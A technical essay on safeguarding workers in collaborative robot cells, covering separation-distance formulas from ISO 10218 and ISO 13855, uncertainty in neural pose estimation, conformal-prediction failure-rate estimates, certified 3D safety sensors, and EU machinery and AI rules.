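ISO/TS 15066 dates from 2016. ISO (2025) has since moved most of its requirements into ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot cells, where a normative (compulsory) Annex L covers separation distance. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) reports that this annex now contains the original formulas. Europe adopted ISO 10218-2 unchanged, and conflicting national standards must be withdrawn by March 2027, according to the Slovak edition, ÚNMS SR's *STN EN ISO 10218-2* (2025).

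The human speeds come from ISO 13855, which ISO (2024) revised a few months earlier. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the new formula as S = K × T + D_DS + Z, where K is the person's speed, T is the total response time, D_DS is the new name for the intrusion distance, and Z is a supplement. With the example's values, this comes to 1.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.177 = 1.017 m. This is 0.125 m shorter than the earlier result because the basic formula assumes a stationary hazard and so leaves out the distance the arm itself moves. The 2024 edition treats moving hazards separately.

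K is 2.0 m/s for hands and arms and 1.6 m/s for walking. An engineer who starts with 2.0 m/s and gets a distance of more than 0.5 m may recalculate with 1.6 m/s, as long as the final distance is at least 0.5 m. The example gives 1.30 m at 2.0 m/s, so 1.6 m/s is acceptable. ISO 10218-2 still refers to the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, but *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* uses the same two speeds with the older formula, so the change of edition does not affect the speeds.

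Neither speed applies to running, jumping or falling, which ISO 13855 excludes. A worker who stumbles towards the arm at 3 m/s travels 1.2 m in 0.4 s, nearly twice the 0.64 m in the table.

### A slower estimate has to earn its delay

Doubling Z_d adds 0.167 m to S. A monitor that takes 50 ms longer adds 0.105 m, because the worker and the arm approach each other at a combined 2.1 m/s. To offset that delay, the monitor would have to reduce the standard uncertainty from 83 to 31 mm.

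Perturbed copies measure the uncertainty but don't reduce it. They let the controller use a small Z_d in good frames, whereas without a monitor it needs one value large enough for bad frames too. If that fixed value would be 0.40 m and the monitor usually outputs 0.167 m, the monitor lowers Z_d by 0.233 m but adds 0.105 m to the separation distance. If a fixed 0.25 m would be enough, the monitor lowers Z_d by only 0.083 m, so the separation distance is shorter without it.

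The same calculation limits the number of copies. If each copy takes 1 ms, going from 10 copies to 30 adds 42 mm to S, while the statistical uncertainty of Z_d falls from about 40 to 22 mm. The extra copies are worth the added distance only if they catch rare jumps. Manoharan and colleagues needed 29 ms per copy on their hardware, and at that speed 300 copies would add about 18 metres to S.

Running the monitor in parallel only partly avoids its delay. The controller could use each new position immediately, together with the previous frame's Z_d, and correct Z_d when the monitor finishes. But it would then use a bad position for 50 ms before the warning arrived, so the reaction time still has to include the delay if safety depends on the warning.

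The reaction time in the formula must be a worst case, since ISO 13855 defines response time as a maximum, but Thumm and colleagues' 66 ms was a median. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) measured the worst case with a light bulb. The robot's controller flashed the bulb, the vision system lowered the arm's speed when it registered the flash, and Bricher and Müller recorded the longest delay in 300 seconds for each network. The delay was longest when the bulb flashed just after the camera had taken an image, because most of the processing then had to run twice. In the example cell, the wait for the next image alone can take 40 ms, which leaves 60 ms of the 0.1 s for everything else.

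Braking can affect the required distance more than perception does. In a worked case in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, the required distance grows by 0.956 m when conditions get worse. Weaker braking adds 0.70 m of this, a 60 ms longer reaction time adds 0.156 m, and greater sensing uncertainty adds 0.10 m. In the example cell, a heavy part that lengthens the stopping time from 0.3 to 0.5 s would add 0.37 m, more than twice the effect of doubling Z_d. An engineer should therefore measure the stopping time with the heaviest part in the gripper before paying for a better network.

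### From distance to speed

The controller usually knows the distance and needs the highest safe speed. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give the formula solved for speed. With a for the arm's deceleration, d for the measured distance, and D for the sum of C, Z_d and Z_r, it is

v_max = √( v_h² + (aT_r)² + 2a(d − D) ) − aT_r − v_h

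An arm that stops from 0.5 m/s in 0.3 s has a deceleration of 1.67 m/s². This gives the following speeds:

| Measured distance | Highest speed, Z_d = 0.167 m | Highest speed, Z_d = 0.333 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1.14 m | 0.50 m/s | 0.37 m/s |
| 0.90 m | 0.31 m/s | 0.18 m/s |
| 0.70 m | 0.15 m/s | stop |

Many cells use a simpler rule. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The arm stops when someone enters the inner field and runs at full speed when the outer field is clear. Between these limits, its speed increases linearly with the person's distance. In the example, the speed would rise from zero at 0.54 m to 0.5 m/s at 1.14 m. At the midpoint, the linear rule gives 0.25 m/s, while the exact formula permits 0.27 m/s. The linear rule never exceeds the exact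 formula's limit anywhere in this range.

That holds only while Z_d stays the same. If Z_d doubles and the line does not move, the arm still travels at 0.25 m/s at the halfway point, although the limit from the formula is now only 0.12 m/s. The controller has to shift both ends of the line outwards by the increase in Z_d.

### Choosing a response

The same rule produces both a wider margin and a lower speed. When Z_d doubles, the arm has to start slowing at 1.31 m instead of 1.14 m, and if the worker is already at 1.14 m, the arm has to slow to 0.37 m/s. The rule suits uncertainty that grows gradually, for example as the light fades.

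A second stereo camera reduces the standard uncertainty from 83 to 59 mm if its errors are independent of the first camera's. That shortens S by 49 mm, but the gain disappears if the extra images add more than 23 ms of processing. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, that limit falls to about 11 ms. The camera's ability to see past the gripper is probably a better reason to buy it. Parma and colleagues instead added a combined radar and camera unit to check the operator's position.

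Stopping is the right response when the uncertainty cannot be credibly estimated, for instance when the wrist is missing from half of the perturbed copies. It is also the most disruptive response, and a cell that relies on it will stop often. In the example, even an arm that has almost come to rest needs 0.54 m of separation, because the worker can move 0.16 m during the reaction time and C, Z_d and Z_r still apply, so a worker who reaches into the tray beside the gripper would stop the arm every time.

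Bricher and Müller therefore combine separation monitoring with power and force limiting, which permits contact within force and pressure limits. When the worker gets too close, the robot arm slows to a speed acceptable for the body part it could hit. In a screwing task with a KUKA arm, this shortened the cycle time by up to 15% compared with conventional safety technology. They describe the work as a feasibility study with few subjects and repetitions, not a system ready for factory use.

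Much of the unnecessary slowing comes from the usual rule's assumption that the worker is always approaching at 1.6 m/s, rather than from uncertainty about the worker's position. In a 15,000-second simulation by Parma and colleagues, an arm that followed this rule averaged 15% of its planned speed and completed 41 laps of its task. A controller that predicted the smallest gap from the person's measured motion completed 994 laps. Some of that gain came because this controller could leave the planned path, while the standard controller could not. A third controller, which limited such detours, had 63% less average path error than the 994-lap version.

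A measured velocity is only useful if the positions used to calculate it are accurate enough. If successive wrist positions have independent errors of 83 mm in the direction of the arm, a velocity calculated from two frames 40 ms apart has an uncertainty of 2.9 m/s, so the assumed 1.6 m/s is the better choice. Averaging over more frames reduces the uncertainty but makes the estimate less current.

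### Thresholds and nuisance stops

Suppose the arm runs at full speed when the worker is more than 1.14 m away and slowly when the worker is closer. If the worker stands still at exactly 1.14 m, random errors put about half of the readings on each side of that threshold. If the errors are independent, the speed command changes about 12 times a second.

The usual remedy is hysteresis, a stricter condition for speeding up than for slowing down. The arm slows at the first reading below 1.14 m but speeds up only after, say, 12 readings in a row above it, which takes about half a second. By chance alone, 12 such readings would occur about once every five and a half minutes. Real errors persist from frame to frame, so requiring a larger distance as well, such as 1.31 m, is sensible. Waiting to speed up only loses production time, whereas waiting one more frame to slow down adds 84 mm to S.

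A graded response also makes false alarms from the monitor less disruptive. If Z_d doubles for a single frame, the permitted speed at 1.14 m falls from 0.50 to 0.37 m/s. In 40 ms the arm can only slow to about 0.43 m/s before it speeds up again. The worker would hardly notice this, whereas a full stop for each of 1,000 false alarms an hour would make the cell unusable.

The controller can also limit the effect of a brief spike in uncertainty by using the last reliable position. A person walking at 1.6 m/s moves at most 0.064 m in 40 ms, so Z_d around the old position needs to grow only from 0.167 to 0.231 m, even if the new frame is useless. After half a second of useless frames, the addition is 0.8 m and the arm has to slow or stop anyway. This method works only if the old position was reliable, which a stable output does not prove.

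Pagliarani and colleagues recommend testing whether the robot stops being unnecessarily cautious once the uncertainty is resolved. In the example cell, an engineer could hide the worker's wrist behind the gripper for two seconds, uncover it, and time how long the arm takes to return to full speed. They also want fallback behaviour to be simple and recognisable, so that a worker who sees the arm slow down can predict what it will do next.

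### When the network has not found the worker

No value of Z_d helps if the network has missed the worker. The controller adds Z_d to the distance the robot must keep from a known position. Without a position for the worker, it treats the area near the arm as empty and permits full speed.

In an example from the York guidance, Wang and colleagues discard any detection with a confidence below 80%, then widen the remaining boxes by one to three standard deviations of the 5 cm calibration error. A worker detected with 81% confidence can therefore get a 15 cm margin, while one detected with 79% gets none. They expect later frames to make up for discarded detections, and they warn against using the method as a robot's only safety system. For separation monitoring, keeping the doubtful detection and giving it a large Z_d would be safer.

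If a worker disappears from the network's output without leaving the cell, the controller can keep the last position and let its uncertainty grow as above. The controller has no last position for someone the network has never detected, so it needs another sensor, such as the laser scanner. A scanner at leg height does not detect an arm reaching forward, so C has to include the length of an outstretched arm, roughly 0.8 m. With the 65 mm supplement from SICK's data sheet as Z_d and the same reaction time, S is about 1.64 m.

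The cell could have the arm keep 1.14 m away while the network locates a person everywhere the scanner detects legs, and 1.64 m away otherwise. If the network missed a worker, the arm would then stay half a metre farther away instead of continuing at full speed.

### Stopping the arm when the uncertainty is too large

Baek and Kröger's control loop stops the robot arm when the distance to the person, with its propagated uncertainty taken into account, violates a safety limit. They write the condition as a ± u ≤ λ, where a is the measured quantity, u its uncertainty and λ the limit. This form suits a speed, which has to stay below its limit, but a distance has to stay above its limit, so the condition for a measured distance d becomes d − u ≥ λ. At a measured distance of 1.5 m with an uncertainty of 0.2 m, the arm in the example cell could keep moving, because 1.3 m is more than 0.975 m, the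 value of S without Z_d.

The calculated uncertainty was off by up to 11% in the tests described earlier. For a Z_d of 167 mm, that is an error of up to 18 mm, which hardly matters when the separation distance is more than a metre.

Baek and Kröger then convert violations into dangerous failures per hour by multiplying N_d, the number of incidents that violate the limit, by the frame rate and by 3,600. This gives an hourly rate only if N_d is an average per frame. At 30 frames a second, a limit of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour would then allow one violation in about 108 billion frames. The formula also counts every violation as a dangerous failure, but a violation is dangerous only if the safety function misses it. If the violation stops the arm, the safety function has worked as intended.

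They conclude from the limb-length experiment that tracking uncertainty must fall by at least two orders of magnitude to satisfy ISO 13849. For the thighs, that would mean a drop from 9 cm to less than 1 mm. This does not seem to follow. An uncertainty of 9 cm requires about 19 cm of extra distance, and the failure rate depends on how often the error exceeds that allowance. A tracker with a typical error of 1 mm that lost the worker once an hour would be far more dangerous.

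### Simulating delay and distance errors together

Baek, Huck and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-aware Risk Assessment of Robotic Systems via Importance Sampling*, kept the safety threshold fixed and tested how often larger uncertainties led to collisions. They simulated three scenarios:

- A person approaches an arm that has a distance sensor at its end (A).
- A person and an arm reach for objects on the same conveyor belt (B).
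- A mobile robot meets a person in a warehouse (C).

The robot dodges in scenarios A and B and stops in scenario C. Each scenario ran with 2,500 combinations of reaction delay and distance error, and part of the distance error grew with the person's speed. The severity of each collision was the estimated force divided by the limit for the body part.

Longer delays and larger errors generally led to more collisions. The exact figures are hard to use. Baek and colleagues report that every run was dangerous once the delay exceeded 4 seconds, but elsewhere they discuss delays of 0.08 and 0.09 seconds. Their table of collision probabilities contains negative values, down to −0.803. An engineer could still copy the study's design by simulating the cell with increasing errors and choosing sensors whose errors stay below the level where collisions become too frequent.

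The study also tested whether importance sampling makes rare collisions easier to measure. The program divided the range of parameters into a grid, used some of the samples to find cells with collisions, and concentrated the rest there. Each scenario had ten runs of 3,000 samples.

| Scenario | Variance with ordinary sampling | Variance with importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| A, arm with distance sensor | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
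| B, shared conveyor belt | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| C, mobile robot | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

The variance fell by 18% in A and 54% in C but nearly tripled in B. Baek and colleagues explain that the dangerous region in B was large, so the method's assumption that collisions are rare was wrong there. Even the best result would only halve the number of samples needed, which is a small reduction when the target is one failure in billions of frames.

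### Learning the slowdown from uncertain positions

A neural network can also learn how much a cell's safety system slows the arm. Faroni, Spanò and colleagues (2025), in *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration*, did this to predict how long a job will take, not to choose a safe speed. Their simulated arm ran at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of full speed, depending on its distance from the person. They recorded 1,000 runs and trained one network to choose among the five levels (classification) and another to predict the speed directly (regression), adding noise to the person's position. Converted from mean squared errors, the typical errors as a percentage of full speed were:

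| Noise in the person's position | Classification | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| 2 cm | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| 5 cm | 4.7% | 3.9% |

Classification did worse on this task in the figures Faroni and colleagues report, although they write that it consistently did better. It did do better when the networks had to predict the speed level some time ahead.

The levels are 25 percentage points apart, so a wrong choice is off by at least that much. The 4.7% error is therefore consistent with the network choosing the wrong level in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with about 0.5% without noise. These mistakes are tolerable in a forecast of cycle time, where errors in both directions partly cancel, but some of them would let the arm move too fast, which is not acceptable in a controller.

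Faroni and colleagues recorded 90 minutes of work in a real packaging cell. A depth camera tracked the operator, who pressed a button to announce each next goal. The network accurately predicted the average slowdown over the next 14 and 19 seconds. A planner could use such a forecast to give the arm a job on the far side of the bench while the worker is busy at the tray. The separation formula would still set the speed limit.

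## Showing that dangerous failures are rare enough

To reach PL d, the example cell must have an average probability of a dangerous failure per hour (PFH_D) below 10⁻⁶. Showing this with 95% confidence by running the cell would take about 3 million hours, or 342 years, even if no dangerous failures occurred. So the engineer has to measure parts of the problem separately and multiply the results instead. Thumm and colleagues did this for their camera system, which forecasts a person's motion and stops a robot arm in time.

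### From past errors to a sphere around each joint

The system takes the last 50 poses, which cover two seconds, and forecasts the next ten at intervals of 40 milliseconds. With 13 joints, each forecast contains 130 positions. The network also outputs a spread for every position, but regions taken directly from that spread miss the true joint far too often. Thumm and colleagues correct them with conformal prediction, a method that uses past errors to build a set that contains the true value with a chosen probability. It starts from a score:

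score = distance between forecast and true position / predicted spread

The spread can differ by direction, so they use its largest value. If the forecast wrist position is 60 mm off and the spread is 20 mm, the score is 3. The calibration then has four steps:

1. Record people whose true joint positions are known, and keep these recordings out of the training data.
2. Calculate the score of each of the n recorded forecasts, separately for each joint and each time step.
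3. Sort the scores from small to large and take the one at position (1 − ε)(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold α.
4. During operation, draw a sphere around each forecast position with a radius of α times the current spread.

The sphere is a conformal prediction set. It contains the true position with a probability of at least 1 − ε, whatever the distribution of the errors and however bad the network is, although a bad network produces very large spheres. This guarantee requires only that new frames and calibration frames are exchangeable, which roughly means that nobody could tell from the data which frames came from which set.

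Thumm and colleagues chose ε = 1 in 10,000, which requires at least 9,999 calibration forecasts. With exactly 9,999, the threshold is the largest score in the recordings. At 25 frames a second, 9,999 successive frames cover less than seven minutes of motion, so many of them show nearly the same movement. The calibration data also came from one person.

If the errors were normally distributed with exactly the predicted spread, α would be 4.6. Calibration roughly doubled the typical radius, so α was probably around 9. At that value, a predicted spread of 20 mm gives a sphere with a radius of 18 cm, and a spread of 50 mm gives a radius of 45 cm.

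To compute the score, an engineer could divide by the combined uncertainty from the perturbed copies and the camera instead of a value from the network, and the guarantee would still hold. This would also partly fix the problem of stable mistakes. Suppose the calibration recordings include the jacket on its hook, and the network places a wrist there, 30 cm from the real one, with a spread of only 2 mm. The score is then 150. If such scores are common enough to set the threshold, every sphere becomes very large and the engineer knows that something is wrong.

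However, the guarantee is an average over all frames. Suppose the gripper hides the wrist in 0.5% of frames and every miss occurs in those frames. The sphere could then miss the wrist in 2% of those frames and still meet the overall limit of 1 in 10,000. The hand is also closest to the robot arm in these frames.

### Frames unlike the calibration data

The guarantee no longer applies when a frame is unlike the calibration recordings, so the system also has two out-of-distribution monitors, one for the camera image and one for the sequence of poses used in the forecast. Each monitor calculates the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights, which shows how strongly the output depends on each weight. Training determines some combinations of weights precisely but barely constrains others. If the current output depends heavily on the barely constrained combinations, the monitor's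 score is high and the system rejects the input.

Both monitors did very well in the tests, but the test cases were easy. The image monitor had an AUROC of 0.998 for telling ordinary frames from pictures of tigers, and the pose monitor had one of 0.986 for detecting sequences in shuffled order. A worker in a rain cape looks much more like the training images than a tiger does. The image monitor also checks only the first image of each pair, so it cannot detect glare that affects only the second.

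Thumm and colleagues set the thresholds to reject about 10% of ordinary inputs. Since a forecast needs 50 poses, a single rejected frame could block forecasts for two seconds. They calculate that even a 5% rejection rate would block 92.3% of forecasts if rejections were independent. They therefore fill each gap with the pose that an earlier forecast predicted for that moment. The system accepts a new forecast only if the last three poses came from real images, because otherwise it could end up forecasting from its own forecasts. Until then it keeps using the old forecast, which covers 40 milliseconds less with each frame and runs out after ten frames.

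This reduced the share of frames with an unusable pose history from 16.6% to 12.6%, a relative drop of 24%, while the average joint error rose by 1.9%. The paper's introduction attributes the 24% to real-world operation, but it comes from Human3.6M, the dataset of recorded motion. The 16.6% is far below the 92.3%, so rejected frames must come in clusters. In the example cell, a cluster might be two seconds of glare, but an old forecast covers only 0.4 seconds.

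Reusing forecasts mainly keeps the arm moving, but it reduces safety. The calibration does not cover reused forecasts, so their spheres no longer have a proven miss rate. Thumm and colleagues argue that an old forecast is more likely than a forecast from a rejected image to resemble the calibration data. That seems right, but stopping the arm would be safer than using either forecast.

### Checking that the arm and the person cannot meet

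The system accounts for the thickness of each body part by enclosing it in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends that runs from one joint to the next. The capsule's radius is the radius of the larger of the two joints' spheres plus the body part's thickness, which comes from a German standard for body measurements. The controller, SARA shield, encloses each link of the robot arm in a capsule too. The planned motion passes if no human capsule touches a robot capsule before the arm has stopped completely.

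The forecasts are 40 milliseconds apart, so the spheres grow at 2 m/s to cover the moments in between. This adds 40 mm halfway between two forecasts.

If every true joint position lies inside its sphere, a passed check rules out contact. The proof assumes that the arm follows its plan closely. It covers the worker's body but not a screwdriver in their hand.

### Estimating dangerous failures per hour

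Thumm and colleagues define two events. F is a prediction failure, in which at least one of the 130 true positions lies outside its sphere. D is a dangerous failure, in which the arm touches the person although the check passed. Because D cannot happen without F, the probability of D is P(F) × P(D | F), where the second factor is the probability of a dangerous contact once a prediction has failed. With N checks an hour,

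PFH_D = N × P(F) × P(D | F)

At one check every 4 milliseconds, N is 900,000.

They measured P(F) on recordings of the test person. Successive forecasts share 49 of their 50 input poses, so one odd movement can produce a long run of failures. To allow for this, they divided the number of forecasts by twice the correlation length, a measure of how long failures persist. They doubled it because the dataset contains each recording twice, offset by one frame. With a correlation length of 20, for example, 40,000 forecasts would count as 1,000. The resulting upper limit on P(F) is 1.3%.

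To estimate P(D | F), they placed the failed forecasts at random positions and orientations around a simulated robot arm, each time at a random moment in a pick-and-place movement. In 265 billion placements, the arm made four contacts that the check had not prevented.

Four events say little about the true rate, so the calculation uses an exact upper confidence limit here too. At the chosen confidence, four observed contacts are compatible with an expected number of up to about 21.5. Dividing by 265 billion gives 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹, and the whole estimate is

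900,000 × 0.013 × 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

Each of the two limits holds with 99.9995% confidence, so together they hold with 99.999%. The result corresponds to one dangerous failure in about 120 years of continuous operation, just inside the range for PL d.

The table compares this result with three alternatives. The ISO 13855 model starts from the same calibrated camera position and increases the sphere's radius at 2 m/s. The single-threshold version calibrates on the largest score in each forecast, so that all 130 spheres hold at once. The radii are calculated from the spheres' median volumes.

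| Method | Typical radius | Upper limit on P(F) | Dangerous contacts | PFH_D at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13855 model | 55 cm | 0.29% | 0 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Forecast, single threshold | 46 cm | 0.046% | 0 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Forecast, separate thresholds | 28 cm | 1.3% | 4 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Forecast without calibration | 14 cm | 18% | 24,722 | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

The last row shows the best reason to use conformal prediction. Without calibration, the limit for the same network on the same recordings is one dangerous failure every 62 hours.

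Thumm and colleagues emphasise that their spheres have a median volume 7.6 times smaller than those of the ISO 13855 model. However, a robot arm has to keep a distance, and the median radius shrinks only by a factor of two, from 55 to 28 cm, which is still useful on a crowded bench. The single threshold may be the better choice for a cautious engineer, since it lowers the limit on PFH_D by a factor of 50 while adding 18 cm to the radius. But one in 20 of its spheres has a radius of more than 1.1 m, compared with 0.9 m for the ISO 13855 model.

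### How much depends on the simulated placements

The network in this system is wrong fairly often. Its failure rate has an upper limit of 1.3%, which would mean 11,700 failed checks an hour. The bound on PFH_D is low because the simulation found that almost none of these failures lead to contact, so the claim depends on how well the simulated placements represent real ones.

The simulated person can be up to 10 m from the robot and is in the arm's path for 2.3 minutes of every hour, but the worker in the example cell sits across the bench from the robot all day. If the risk rose in proportion to time in the path, 2.5 minutes an hour would put the bound slightly over the limit for PL d, and 30 minutes an hour would raise it to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, about 12 times the limit.

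Random placement also assumes that prediction failures are no more likely near the arm than far from it. In a real cell, failures are probably more common near the arm, because it hides the worker's wrist when the two are close together. Human3.6M was recorded without a robot, so it contains no examples of this. I think this is the weakest point in the estimate, and more placements would not fix it.

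A much larger simulation would reduce the sampling error and, if contacts kept occurring at the observed rate, bring the bound down towards 1.8 × 10⁻⁷. In the present simulation, a fifth contact would have raised the bound to about 1.03 × 10⁻⁶, just above the limit. The estimate may also be too high in one respect. The camera delivers a new image only every 40 milliseconds, so about ten successive checks use the same forecast, but the calculation counts each check as a separate chance of failure.

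The 99.999% confidence covers only chance variation within this test. The test recordings show a single person, and the correction for overlapping forecasts cannot account for differences between people. Thumm and colleagues also removed all test data in which a body part moved faster than 2 m/s, because ISO 13855 assumes this does not happen. These fast movements are probably among the hardest to forecast.

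The system assumes that exactly one person is always present. If the network stops detecting that person, the system treats the frame as out of distribution and uses the old forecast. The estimate does not include a second worker who walks up to the bench, or a worker the network never detects.

The two monitors take 45 of the 66 milliseconds of computing time, but in the evaluation the monitoring removed only 2 of 436 prediction failures, which left the PFH_D practically unchanged. Thumm and colleagues note that it could be crucial in other settings, and I would not remove it based on a test with hardly any unusual inputs. But 66 milliseconds is longer than the 40 between frames, so unless the computer works on several frames at once, it has to skip some, whereas the evaluation used all of them. The team lists real-time guarantees and a test on more varied motion data as future work.

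The estimate does not apply directly to the system that stopped the real Franka arm. It uses data from pairs of ordinary cameras in Human3.6M, while the robot test used one depth-sensing camera, which has different errors.

### Why a low failure rate is not enough for PL d

Thumm and colleagues call their bound "necessary but not sufficient" for PL d, because ISO 13849-1 also has requirements for the hardware and the development process. NewTec, a German safety engineering company, summarises the main quantities:

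- The category describes how well the structure of the control system withstands faults and how it behaves after one.
- MTTF_D is the mean operating time until a component fails dangerously.
- Diagnostic coverage measures how reliably the system detects its own dangerous faults.
- A common-cause failure disables several redundant parts at once.

Systems usually reach PL d through Category 3 with a high MTTF_D and medium diagnostic coverage, according to *ISO 13849-1:2023*, an online guide to the standard. Category 3 normally means two channels, so that a single fault cannot disable the safety function. Category 4 adds stricter diagnostics, with coverage above 99% according to IEEE's *Safety of Machinery* (2023). Thumm and colleagues' system has one channel. If its computer freezes, no second one can stop the arm, so the system cannot meet Category 3 on its own, however good the forecasts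 are.

The PFH_D calculated above also covers different failures from the standard's. Engineers normally derive PFH_D from the failure rates of components such as relays and processors. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a technical report on the calculation, uses Markov models, which describe a control system as moving between states such as "working", "failed and detected" and "failed and undetected". Thumm and colleagues instead count wrong forecasts made while the hardware is working correctly. A complete estimate needs to include both kinds of failure. If the hardware contributed another 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, the total would be 1.12 × 10⁻⁶ and the system would miss PL d.

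Diagnostic coverage is the rate of detectable dangerous failures divided by the rate of all dangerous failures. Self-tests can detect hardware faults such as a dead pixel row or a frozen processor, but they don't check for wrong joint positions, which are not hardware faults. The nearest equivalent to a self-test for those is the out-of-distribution monitor. If we treated the prediction failures as faults, its coverage would be 2/436, or 0.5%, while medium coverage starts at 90%. The comparison is rough because most of the 436 failures were harmless, but it shows that such monitors detect a far smaller share of failures than ordinary diagnostics do.

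A second channel doesn't solve the problem by itself either. Two computers running the same network protect against a broken processor, but both will miss the same crouching worker. Separately trained networks probably share many mistakes too, as Schwaiger and colleagues' test of a second person detector suggested. To catch these shared mistakes, the second channel has to work on a different principle. DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017) contains many example circuits for conventional two-channel controls. It explains an earlier edition of the standard but is still a good guide to what assessors expect.

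### The robot standard and European law

Nelson Shea (2025), who is responsible for technical compliance at Teradyne Robotics, explains in *Warning! Explicit Content* that ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, had its first major upgrade since 2011 last year. The main change for a cell like this one is that functional safety requirements are now explicit, where the old edition often only implied them. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* also lists cybersecurity rules and new robot classes, each with its own functional safety requirements and test methods. The United States has adopted the standard as R15.06-2025, which according to ANSI, the American standards institute, replaces the 2012 version and includes a separate part for users.

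The rules for positioning light curtains and flat laser scanners are clear, but DGUV points out that the current German edition of ISO 13855 mentions protective devices with a three-dimensional detection zone without specifying how to position them. The builder of the example cell therefore has to justify the position of the overhead camera in the risk assessment.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive, applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work. *The new European Machinery Regulation*, published by BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety, explains that the regulation adds requirements for AI-driven machines because the old rules did not cover them adequately.

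One of these requirements could directly affect the example cell. Builders can often assess a machine's conformity themselves, but a third party must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", according to a European Parliament summary. It isn't clear whether this includes a network whose weights are fixed after training. A builder who wants the network to perform a safety function should settle the question with a notified body, an organisation authorised to make such assessments, before buying the cameras.

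The AI Act would have imposed a second set of duties, but the EU has amended it. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It moved machinery to a part of the AI Act under which far fewer obligations apply directly. KAN, which represents occupational safety interests in German standardisation, writes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will in future appear only in the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission still has to write those requirements, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the deadline as 2 August 2028.

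| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI is in force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's duties for AI embedded in other products apply, and the Commission must have added AI requirements for machinery |

A builder who sells the cell in 2027 therefore has to follow the Machinery Regulation without knowing the detailed AI requirements. Ståhl and Romani (2026) criticise this gap in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes, so the emergency brake never engages. Afterwards, no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Manufacturers can use the standards written for the AI Act in the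 meantime, but Ståhl and Romani object that standards cannot create protections the law does not guarantee.

They are right about the gap, though the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements still apply to the braking system during it. Whatever the law requires, the engineer can also learn from the forklift case now by having the cell store the images, joint positions and uncertainty for the seconds before every stop and every contact, so that somebody can later find out what went wrong.

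### What the certified sensors of 2026 certify

Two new 3D safety systems relevant to the example cell reached PL d this summer. Neither is evidence that certifiers now accept neural networks as safety sensors.

The first is SR-1 from the Cincinnati company Sensory Robotics. It measures distances from the travel time of light, slows the robot arm as somebody approaches and stops it if they get too close. Vision Systems Design's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* (2026) lists PL d, Category 3 and a PFH_D of 1.73 × 10⁻⁷, or one dangerous failure in about 660 years. The assessment covered questions such as whether the system fails safely when a sensor or controller fails, according to the University of Cincinnati's *Fences down, human-robot collaboration up for Sensory Robotics* (2026).

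Sensory Robotics does not say in its announcement whether the certified function contains a learned component. The company has also adopted university research on predicting human motion, but plans to sell it as part of a separate platform called SR-Insight.

The other is ADAR One from the Norwegian company Sonair, which locates people and objects with ultrasound. Robotics 24/7's *Sonair unveils world’s first safety-certified 3D ultrasonic sensor for human-robot collaboration* (2026) gives its rating as PL d with a PFH below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. The certifier exida also assessed it against IEC 61496, the standard for sensors that protect people. Sonair's chief executive says the sensor works beneath any camera or AI system and independently checks whether the space around a robot is safe. The company says no combination of cameras and AI currently offers a certified check of this kind. Sonair has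 an interest in saying so, but I know of no certified product that disproves the claim.

A camera's certified range matters. An earlier camera, SICK's safeVisionary2, reached PL c in 2023 with a safety range of 2 m (Allinson, 2023, *SICK launches 'first' 3D ToF camera with PL c*). In the example cell, a bench 2 m below the camera would be at the very edge of that range.

These products' PFH figures describe how often faults leave the device unable to do its job. How well a working device detects people is assessed separately, and for the network this is the difficult part. Comparing the PFH figures with the 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ of Thumm and colleagues therefore does not show that ultrasound is six times safer than their network.

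### Should a neural network carry the safety function?

Vendors often describe their robots as having AI on top of a certified safety layer, but this doesn't specify what the AI is allowed to do. The network carries part of the safety function if its output can ever let the arm move faster, or closer to the worker, than the certified sensor alone would allow. If its output can only slow the arm further, a mistake reduces production but doesn't make the robot less safe.

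By this test, the network in the previous section's arrangement has a safety function, because it locates the worker, which lets the arm come half a metre closer than the laser scanner alone would allow.

EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* argues that the part that stops the robot should follow defined, verifiable rules rather than rely on a learned system. Its reason is that nobody fully understands how a learned system behaves in every situation, so the system has no true fail-safe state. The argument is strongest for faults that no test set contains, since nobody can list everything that might confuse a pose network.

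One of its examples, however, shows that fixed rules are also limited by the list of hazards they are based on. In 2018, a warehouse robot in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. The robot had worked as designed, but nobody had planned for what it was carrying.

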